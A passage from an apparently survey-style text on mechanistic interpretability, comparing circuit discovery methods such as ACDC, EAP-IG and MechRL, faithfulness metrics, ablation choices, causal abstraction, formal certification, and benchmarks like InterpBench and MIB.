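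*MechRL* also narrows the search, keeping the 3,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores. A policy network then receives the scores, a record of the edges still present and the current faithfulness. At each step it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut every edge leaving one component, or stop. Its reward is the change in

$$\Phi=w\left(1-\frac{k}{K}\right)-\lambda\max(0,\ f^*-f)$$

where $k$ of the $K$ candidate edges remain, $f$ is the faithfulness and $f^*$ is the target. The first term favours smaller circuits, and the second imposes a heavy penalty when faithfulness drops below the target.

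After training on 12 behaviours, the policy found circuits for seven new ones. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept would have been left out of a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG score alone. Deleting these edges reduced faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours, so the policy had learned to correct some of the errors in the scores. It cannot recover an edge outside the initial pool of 3,000, so the experiments left out the continuation of repeated text, which needed a pool of about 16,000 edges to yield a faithful circuit.

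### How the methods compare

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and true patching scores on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's throughout, and the gap was largest when the model had to name a word's category or make a verb agree with its subject. In the verb task, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because they lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP block. True patching scores did much better than either gradient method on IOI when the loss was the logit difference. Circuits found with true patching soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG circuits levelled off at about 0.6.

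The same study showed why comparing a circuit with a known one is a poor substitute for testing it. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. On Greater-Than, the equivalent circuit reached 51%. A few missing edges can disconnect the rest of a circuit, and counting shared components doesn't give those edges any extra weight.

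Overlap is also symmetrical, so it cannot show when faithfulness across tasks differs by direction. The circuits for naming a word's category and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.58, measured as the share of all components found in either circuit that were in both. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task.

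Bhaskar and colleagues ran a harder version of IOI with 30 sentence templates and tested the circuits on new examples. With 200 examples for the search and about 1,100 edges in each circuit, Edge Pruning's circuit had a KL divergence of 0.25 from the full model, compared with 0.92 for ACDC's and 3.47 for EAP's. Choosing between the two names at random would give 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits both did worse than chance. ACDC took 18,783 seconds, nearly seven times as long as Edge Pruning, while EAP took 21 seconds. With only one template, the three methods were much closer.

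*MechRL* compares methods on ten behaviours by the smallest circuit each finds with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. The table shows six of these behaviours, with scores in brackets where a method did not reach 0.9. The EAP-IG circuits use scores based on the logit difference.

| Behaviour | ACDC edges | ACDC forward passes | EAP-IG edges | *MechRL* edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
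| Greater-Than | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 |
| Completing an acronym | 103 | 3,401 | 100 | 445 |
| Naming a function's next argument | 502 | 19,940 | 2,000 | 725 (0.89) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | 3,000 (just under 0.9) | 290 |
| Naming a country's capital | 113 (0.72) | 5,171 | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

ACDC's circuits were smaller than the trained policy's on nine of the ten behaviours. The policy needed about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, but its training had taken about 600,000, and each new behaviour in the table required roughly 40,000 more training passes. EAP-IG used by far the least compute and did well on tasks with a compact mechanism. On the syllogism, a researcher with only the EAP-IG result might conclude that the mechanism is spread over thousands of edges, even though ACDC had found a faithful circuit of 108 edges.

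ACDC appears to perform much better in *MechRL* than in the comparison by Bhaskar and colleagues. The number of templates may explain part of the difference, since each IOI variant in *MechRL* used one template and 20 pairs of inputs. Benchmarks such as MIB and InterpBench fix the tasks to make results comparable, but no ranking of these methods holds for every task and scoring metric.

### Why no fast method can guarantee the smallest circuit

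Some of these failures may disappear with better algorithms, but finding the smallest circuit is also hard in a mathematical sense. Consider a network whose first layer has components $A_1, A_2, \dots$, all equal to 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Each of $n$ units in the second layer reads some of them, and the output requires all $n$ units to be on:

$$B_j=\min\left(1,\sum_{i\in S_j}A_i\right),\qquad y=\max\left(0,\ \sum_{j=1}^{n}B_j-(n-1)\right)$$

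$S_j$ is the set of first-layer components that feed unit $j$. To keep $y=1$, a circuit must retain at least one component from every $S_j$. Finding the fewest components that do this is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Minimizing the number of edges instead is no easier, because each retained component needs its own edge from the input.

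Checking that a circuit is sufficient on *every* input is also hard. A network can encode a logical formula, outputting 1 when the input makes the formula true and 0 otherwise. If the corrupted input makes the formula false, an empty circuit always outputs 0. That circuit matches the network on every input only if no input makes the formula true, and determining this is another hard problem. Researchers instead test a sample of inputs, so the circuit may not match the network on the rest.

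Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied many circuit discovery questions for multi-layer perceptrons in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). They proved that many are intractable, and that many of those remain intractable in general even if an approximate answer is enough. They also identified more modest questions that an algorithm can answer efficiently.

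These results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out a method that works well on the networks that training produces. But a fast method can guarantee the smallest circuit only if those networks have some special property, and none of the methods above comes with a proof that they do. ACDC cannot even guarantee that every edge in its final circuit is necessary, because it never retests an edge it has kept, and later removals may make that edge redundant. The circuit that a method returns may therefore be larger than the smallest one with the same score.

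## How is faithfulness measured, and what does the score depend on?

Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% for the IOI circuit by dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's. This gives the circuit credit for anything the model would still score with every component ablated. A common correction subtracts that baseline:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

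Here $m$ is a measure of performance such as the logit difference, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with everything ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this form. If the full model scores 4.0, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, the circuit's faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.80. Faithfulness goes above 1 when the circuit scores higher than the full model. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) counts a circuit as faithful at 0.85 or above and reports values over 1 without capping them.

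The logit difference compares only two tokens. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 10, "John" 6 and "the" 5, while the circuit gives them 4, 0 and 5. The difference between the names is 4 in both cases, so the circuit scores a perfect 1, but its preferred answer is "the". A score based on the KL divergence takes every token into account:

$$1-\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(M\,\|\,C)}{D_{\text{KL}}(M\,\|\,\varnothing)}$$

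If the divergence from the full model is 2.0 for the empty circuit and 0.3 for the circuit being tested, the score is 1 − 0.3/2.0 = 0.85. The score cannot exceed 1, because any departure from the full model counts as an error, even if it improves performance. Some researchers skip the normalisation, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the divergence itself.

Researchers usually average the score over many prompts, which can hide large errors. If a circuit scores 1.6 on one prompt and 0.4 on another, its average is a perfect 1.0 (100%), although it is far from the full model on both. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the IOI circuit matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual prompts. On a few prompts, the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model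 gives the two names nearly equal logits, because the score's denominator is then close to zero.

The score also depends on whether you average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, the circuit's are 2 and 4, and the baseline is zero. Averaging first gives 100%. Dividing first gives 200% and 80%, which average to 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages for the same circuit by dividing first.

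### Completeness and minimality in practice

Wang and colleagues' completeness test requires a search over many sets of heads. Several later studies instead use the necessity test, which needs less computation, and measure how much of the behaviour survives when they ablate the circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* applies the faithfulness formula above to the result, so the ideal value is 0. If the behaviour survives, the circuit may have left out a working part, or backup components may have become active only because of the ablation.

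For minimality, the usual test is to remove one component or edge at a time. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how weak this test can be. Their example network combines six components with exclusive or (⊕), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0$$

Equal terms cancel, so the network's output is $x_2$. A removed component contributes 0, and a circuit is faithful here if it outputs $x_2$ for every input.

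| Standard | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is indispensable | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the circuit | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit is faithful | $v_1$ |

The circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ passes every one-at-a-time test, even though $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel each other and could both be removed. Real circuits have similar redundancy. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains language models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges. In seven cases the resulting IOI circuit was small enough to check every subset, and in five of them a smaller subset was also faithful.

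### How the published circuits fared in statistical tests

A score of 0.8 is hard to judge without something to compare it with, so Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) designed statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* and applied them to six circuits. Two are synthetic circuits from Tracr, which compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so the correct circuit is known. Researchers had found the other four by hand, for IOI, Greater-Than, induction (continuing repeated text) and Docstring, in which a small transformer predicts the next argument name in the description of a Python function.

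Three of the tests are strict. They assume that the circuit is ideal and look for evidence against it.

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts. The circuit fails if there is good evidence that the split is more uneven than 60 to 40.
- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
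- **Minimality:** the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of the new edges, which they presume to be useless. Removing any of the circuit's own edges should have a larger effect than at least 90% of these removals.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
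| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test does not measure the size of the errors. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that makes large errors equally often in both directions passes. A pass is also weaker evidence than a fail, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw.

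Circuits that fail the strict tests can still do well on two more flexible ones, which compare each circuit with random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. Ablating any of the four circuits found by hand also did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. Beating random circuits of equal size is easy, though. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of 75 circuits did better than all 100 random circuits it was compared with. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sets a harder baseline by repeating the whole search after shuffling the labels within each pair of inputs. Even a circuit that beats this baseline may not be minimal or unique.

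Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. When they replaced activations with those from a corrupted input, ablating the whole model did less damage on these two tasks than ablating only the circuit. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros. Overwriting every edge with corrupted activations gives the model's normal output for the corrupted input, whereas overwriting only the circuit mixes signals from two inputs. The result therefore depends partly on which replacement values the researcher uses.

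### Six choices behind every score

Miller and colleagues identified six ways in which ablation experiments differ.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the nodes | Whole layers, attention heads and MLP blocks, single neurons |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, the value on another input, or noise |
| Token positions | Every position, or only those the circuit does not specify |
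| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. They then re-tested three published circuits.

Wang and colleagues scored the IOI circuit by replacing nodes with their averages, treating each token position separately. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, the score rose substantially. It fell when they replaced the averages with values from another input, though this difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered it. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so ablating edges at those positions tests their hypothesis most closely. This method gave a median score well over 100%. The score also rose steadily with the number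 of sentences averaged, and it was higher for sentences that named the giver before the recipient.

The Docstring circuit's original evaluation ablated nodes using values from another input. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit scored much better with averages than with values from another input. A researcher who started with averages would therefore have trusted the circuit more than one who started with values from another input. Scores were low when the test kept only the circuit's specified token positions, which suggests that important computation happens at other positions in the prompt.

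The third circuit, Sports Players, comes from Pythia-2.8B, a language model that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When every component is replaced by its average (an empty circuit), the model is right about 33% of the time, the same as guessing. When the replacement values come from a corrupted prompt instead, both the empty circuit and the published circuit score 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names a player of a different sport and so supplies a wrong answer. The original study aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit, so these scores do not refute it.

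A Tracr model shows why no single method can settle these disagreements. At each position in a string, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same in the clean and corrupted inputs. Replacing this edge's signal with its corrupted value therefore changes nothing, and by that test the edge doesn't belong in the circuit. Zeroing the signal destroys the information, so under zero ablation the edge does belong. Conmy and colleagues used the zero-ablation circuit as their reference, but the three search methods they tested replaced signals with corrupted values or approximated doing so, and none fully recovered the reference. After Miller and colleagues removed the unneeded edges from the reference and made all three methods work on edges, every method recovered it perfectly.

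They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". In the IOI task, a researcher who wants to include in the circuit the mechanism that decides a name should come next needs zero ablation. One who takes that decision for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name should use mean ablation. Some other choices have a correct answer. A circuit specified as edges needs an edge-level test, and one specified at certain positions needs a test at those positions.

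The problem persists in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* found its Docstring circuits using values from corrupted prompts. When they were tested with average values instead, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. One response is to repeat the experiment with a second method, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does by re-running its main zero-ablation experiments with averages.

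### When an empty circuit is good enough

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, came across an extreme case in symbolic regression, the task of finding an equation that fits a set of numbers. They studied a transformer that writes such equations one symbol at a time, and searched for the heads and MLP blocks that produce particular operations.

For addition and multiplication, replacing activations with averages gave circuits with no components. These two operations are so common in the data that the model defaults to them even when every component is ablated, so an empty circuit was enough to reproduce the behaviour. This would make the denominator of the normalised score close to zero, which is a good reason to report the baseline as well as the final score.

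The researchers switched to values from corrupted inputs for these operations, but this did not fully suppress addition either. With every component ablated, addition was the model's first choice only 16% of the time, but it was among the top three 99% of the time.

Across eight operations, van Breda and Acar found 28 circuits, of which 13 passed their tests for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. One of the 13 ranked the logarithm first in 66% of test cases, compared with 31% for the full model. The search penalised circuits only for doing worse than the full model, so it could accept one that did much better. They still recommend averages for most operations, because using averages produced correct circuits more often, and smaller ones.

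### Testing the explanation as well as the parts

None of these scores measures whether the analyst is right about what the parts compute. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, requires the analyst to specify each node's role as well as the important paths. As Miller and colleagues describe it, the method replaces activations with others that should make no difference if the explanation is right.

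Suppose an analyst claims that a node detects whether a number is even, but the node passes on the remainder after division by 4. An ordinary faithfulness test leaves the node alone, so it cannot reveal the mistake. Causal scrubbing might replace the node's activation for 4 with its activation for 6. If the claim were right, the output would stay the same, because both numbers are even. But the activation changes from 0 to 2, and if later components use that difference, the output changes and the explanation fails.

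Full causal scrubbing copies the network's calculations for every path, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did, which is often impractical in deep networks. It is also a hard test to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained with most of their weights at zero to make their circuits simpler. Even in these models, one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy in early experiments than a test based on averages, which the study used instead.

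Causal abstraction is a more general theory of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. The analyst writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables and matches each variable to part of the network. The analyst then uses an interchange intervention to change the algorithm and the network in the same way, and compares their outputs.

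For example, consider the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are alike in being matched or unmatched:

$$y=\big((x_1=x_2)=(x_3=x_4)\big)$$

One possible algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and compares the two answers. When both pairs match, it outputs "true". The analyst then replaces the left-pair answer with the one from another input, where the left pair does not match. The algorithm now compares "false" with "true" and outputs "false". If the network's corresponding activations carry the left-pair answer, swapping them in the same way should also change its output to "false". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree.

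Networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Researchers therefore learn an alignment map, which rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then swap some of those coordinates and convert the result back. Most use only linear maps, which in effect rotate the activations.

### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

The theory doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a linearity restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for each required output, every layer has some activation that produces it. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from the activations and make a swap produce whatever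 the algorithm prescribes. A perfect match with an unrestricted map therefore gives no evidence about which algorithm the network uses.

The experiments also covered networks that cannot do the task, which the theorem does not. They tested an algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) with one intermediate variable, the order of the names, on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

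The same study offers one answer to this objection. A map trained on one set of names had low accuracy when tested on another. It had fit those particular names rather than a general mechanism, so a test on new names, or a comparison with an untrained network, would have exposed the false match. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs.

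Another answer is to keep using only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do store some that way. It ties the choice of map to a wider question about which operations on a network should count as evidence. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable the analyst is looking for. More flexible maps increased the risk, and one made the subject's gender appear to control whether a verb was singular or plural.

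*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that even if the network and the algorithm agree under every matching intervention, this may not show where the network represents each variable. Constructive abstraction, a stricter version of the theory, therefore assigns each variable a separate block of the network.

### Proving that a circuit matches

All of these tests use a finite sample of inputs and replacement values. Hadad and colleagues instead borrow tools from neural network verification, which can prove that a property holds for every input in a continuous region. They offer two guarantees. Let $f_G$ be the full network, $f_C$ the circuit, $\alpha$ the values that replace the removed components, and $\mathcal{Z}$ the set of all inputs within a small distance of some examples $x_j$. The input guarantee fixes $\alpha$ and requires

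$$\|f_C(z\mid\alpha)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z\in\mathcal{Z}$$

The patching guarantee instead requires

$$\|f_C(x_j\mid\alpha)-f_G(x_j)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every reachable } \alpha$$

where "reachable" means that the removed components would take these values on some input in $\mathcal{Z}$. In both cases, $\delta$ is the largest difference in output that the analyst will accept.

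To prove the input guarantee, the researchers join a copy of the circuit to the full network and feed both the same input. A verification program then bounds how far apart their outputs can be. For the patching guarantee, the circuit receives the example, while the full network receives any input from the region and supplies the replacement values. The search removes one component at a time, as ACDC does with edges, but keeps a removal only if the program can certify the smaller circuit.

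They tested this on small image classifiers from the verification literature. The nodes were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets, with each filter producing one channel. The table shows how often circuits from ordinary searches met the guarantees, and what it took to find circuits that always did. Where a cell in the last two columns has two figures, the first is for the input guarantee and the second is for the patching guarantee.

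| Images | Ordinary circuits that met the input guarantee | Ordinary circuits that met the patching guarantee (zeros / averages) | Components in certified circuit | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (runways) | 9.5% | 57.1% / 63.3% | 6.8 / 5.4 | 3 min / 3 min |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 58.0% / 55.7% | 15.8 / 17.0 | 10 min / 12 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 38.0% / 40.5% | 29.6 / 34.3 | 17 min / 48 min |
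| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 46.4% / 33.3% | 19.2 / 65.6 | 50 min / 90 min |

The certified circuits were about as large as the ordinary ones, so the main drawback of certification is the extra time it takes. An ordinary search took less than a second. Current verification tools cannot handle state-of-the-art models, and Hadad and colleagues expect their method to scale only as those tools improve.

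Certification can also strengthen the claim that a circuit is minimal. A greedy search ends with a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary scores lack this property. For example, the 13-head IOI circuit came closer to GPT-2 small's logit difference than the 26-head circuit did. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds when their two guarantees are combined, provided that the patching region contains the input region and any mixture of reachable activations is also reachable.

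These guarantees concern a circuit's output, whereas *Certified Circuits* certifies that the discovery method would return the same circuit after a limited number of changes to its dataset. Each kind of certificate holds only within the range of changes the analyst has chosen. For example, a certificate for small changes in pixel values around CoinRun's training levels would not cover a level with the coin somewhere else.

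## Does a high score pick out the right circuit when the mechanism is known?

Nobody knows the correct circuit for a behaviour in GPT-2 small, so researchers can judge a new circuit only against other scores or an earlier analysis. Even the IOI circuit is an unreliable standard. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) patched the model's components one at a time on 10,000 IOI sentences. Patching some components outside the published circuit changed the answer more often than patching some inside it. Other studies therefore start from a known algorithm, build a network that implements it, and check whether discovery methods find it.

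### Building a network around a known algorithm

The algorithm usually starts as a program in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Some operations act on each position separately, as an MLP block does, and others gather information from several positions, as an attention head does. For example, the program that computes the proportion of "x" characters marks each "x" as 1 and every other character as 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. The compiler Tracr turns the first step into the weights of an MLP block and the second into the weights of an attention head. *Tracr* (2023) compares interpretability research without such test cases to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

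Compiled weights are simple enough that another network can often recover a working program from them. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover the RASP program from the weights. It reproduced just over 30% of the test programs exactly, while more than 70% of its programs behaved identically to the originals. Many of its programs therefore behaved correctly but differed from the ones compiled into the weights.

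Ordinary training doesn't produce networks like these. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of a Tracr network's weights and activations are zero, and that it never stores several features in overlapping directions, as trained networks are thought to do. For their benchmark, InterpBench, they trained new transformers to carry out the same computations with more natural-looking weights. They assigned each component of the compiled network $H$ to a component of the new network $N$, then trained $N$ to keep two quantities small:

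$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}=\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\big(H(b;\,V\leftarrow s),\ N(b;\,\Pi(V)\leftarrow s)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}}=\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ N(b;\,U\leftarrow s)\big)$$

Here $V\leftarrow s$ means running the network on input $b$ but giving component $V$ the value it has on input $s$. $\Pi(V)$ is the part of $N$ assigned to $V$, $U$ is a component with no assignment, and $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$. The first quantity comes from an earlier method and uses the matched swaps of causal abstraction. Gupta and colleagues added the second. A third term rewards correct answers without intervention.

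A small example shows why the second quantity is necessary. Suppose the algorithm is $y=3x+2$ and the trained network computes

$$y=(3a+2)+u_1+u_2,\qquad a=x,\quad u_1=x,\quad u_2=-x$$

where only $a$ has an assignment. The network always gives the right answer, and swapping $a$ has exactly the effect the algorithm prescribes, because $u_1$ and $u_2$ cancel. But swapping $u_1$ alone changes the output, so the strict loss penalises this solution.

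InterpBench contains 86 networks, 85 based on RASP programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. They have up to four attention heads per layer, while most compiled networks have one or two, so there are spare heads for a discovery method to reject. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right output every time on the validation data.

This guarantee covers only the kind of intervention used in training. A spare component can still contribute a constant, which swapping values between inputs doesn't reveal. When Gupta and colleagues zeroed components instead, the typical spare component had no effect in most networks, but in one network it changed the output 75% of the time. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

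### How well discovery methods find the planted circuit

Gupta and colleagues ran five discovery methods on the 16 main networks and scored each by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ACDC scored significantly higher than EAP and both versions of Subnetwork Probing, one of which learns a mask over nodes and the other over edges. It did not differ significantly from EAP-IG, but a test on 16 networks could easily miss a modest difference. The way the networks were made may partly explain this ranking. Training them to perfect agreement left very small gradients, which Gupta and colleagues suggest could explain why EAP and Subnetwork Probing did poorly.

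In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) both trained and tested their method, Graph Circuit Learning, on networks with known circuits. The method is a graph neural network that passes information between neighbouring edges before scoring each one. Its inputs are the gradients and the clean and corrupted activations for every edge. It learns from 25 networks which edges belong to the planted circuit, then predicts the circuits of 16 others.

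The researchers kept networks with matching programs or circuits on the same side of the split. They found that InterpBench is less varied than its size suggests, and dropped 48 of its networks because they duplicated the circuits of eight others they kept.

On the 16 test networks, the learned method had a median AUROC of 0.946, close to the best of the older methods. Without the exchange of information between edges, its median fell to 0.926. EAP-IG had the highest median in the main comparison, which used ten fixed circuit sizes, but ACDC came first when Tan and colleagues calculated the AUROC from every available threshold.

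The results look worse when a method must return a circuit no larger than the planted one. The learned method then had a median precision of 0.534 (about half of the edges it returned were right) and a median recall of 0.462 (it found a little under half of the planted edges). ACDC and EAP did better on both measures, although their AUROCs were slightly lower.

AUROC can be this misleading because circuits are small. The median planted circuit contained 5.7% of its network's edges. In a network with 1,000 edges, that would be 57 edges inside the circuit and 943 outside. With an AUROC of 0.946, the average circuit edge would rank below about 51 outside edges, nearly as many as the circuit contains.

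Tan and colleagues also measured how well each method's circuits preserved the networks' behaviour. Both versions of Subnetwork Probing beat the learned method, as expected, since they optimise for this. But the edge version found the planted edges only about as well as the learned method, and the node version did worse. Choosing the method with the better behavioural score would therefore not have recovered the known circuit any better.

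### What MIB measures

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with fixed tasks, models and input pairs. One track tests methods that locate a single variable, such as the carried digit in an addition. The other tests circuit discovery on IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, using four pretrained models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. This track also includes an InterpBench-style network with a planted IOI circuit.

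For the pretrained models, MIB scores a method by the faithfulness of its circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If $C_k$ is the method's circuit with a share $k$ of the edges and $f$ is the normalised faithfulness score, the two measures are

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that perform the task well, even if they outperform the full model. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, counts any departure from the full model as an error, so 0 is best. The table gives some of the results published in April 2025. The first column of figures is the AUROC on the planted circuit, where higher is better, and the others are CMD.

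| Method | Planted IOI circuit | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
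| UGS (learned mask) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |

EAP-IG with averaging over inputs did best overall. Patching each edge measures the effects that EAP and EAP-IG only estimate. It had the best CMD on GPT-2 small but, surprisingly, did worse than a random ranking on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is so slow. It also tests edges one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are ablated together. These results show that a method with a near-perfect CMD on one network can still fail to find the right edges in another. They don't prove that its GPT-2 circuits are wrong, since the two results come from different networks.

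CMD also depends very little on small circuits, the ones people hope to interpret, because circuits with less than 10% of the edges cover only a tenth of the integral's range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they contained every edge would score 0.75 on MIB's ten sizes, the same as the random ranking on GPT-2 small.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

A method may return a poor circuit because its search missed a better one, or because the score ranked the better one lower. Geng and colleagues isolated the second problem by scoring ready-made circuits of equal size. They used ten InterpBench networks and the published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and acronym completion. They generated up to 180 candidates from each reference circuit by replacing between one component and 75% of its components with others from outside the circuit.

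They then measured each circuit in two ways. Validation faithfulness, $F$, is the KL divergence from the intact model on 100 prompts, with its sign reversed so that higher is better. Held-out agreement, $Q$, is how often the circuit gives the intact model's answer on 100 other prompts. For Greater-Than, $Q$ is instead the share of answers that are correct. The researchers always calculated $Q$ with resampling ablation, but they tried resampling, mean and zero ablation for $F$. If $B$ is the circuit with better held-out agreement and $W$ the worse one, the pair is misranked when

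$$Q(B)>Q(W)\quad\text{but}\quad F(W)>F(B)$$

When both measurements used resampling, $F$ misranked 4.4–7.8% of candidate pairs for the published circuits and 0.7–16.3% for the InterpBench networks. Changing the ablation could greatly increase the error rate. On Greater-Than, it rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zero ablation, about the same as random guessing. In one InterpBench network, zero ablation gave an altered circuit a higher score than the planted one in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, the altered circuit's agreement with the model was 61 percentage points lower on average.

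Geng and colleagues next ran four discovery methods 30 times per task and compared circuits from the same method. On the four tasks with published circuits, $F$ with resampling misranked 13.2% of pairs from edge-level Subnetwork Probing, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. Changing the formula for $F$ made little difference. Over all these pairs, the misranking rate was 18.0% for the KL divergence, 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for a similar score based on probabilities.

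### Restoring the intact signals

Their explanation is context distortion, the change in what a circuit's components receive when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Suppose an attention head multiplies a useful signal by a background level that is always 1 in the intact network. Setting the background to zero makes the head's output zero, even though the intact network relies on that head. Another circuit that doesn't need the background still works, so it gets the higher score.

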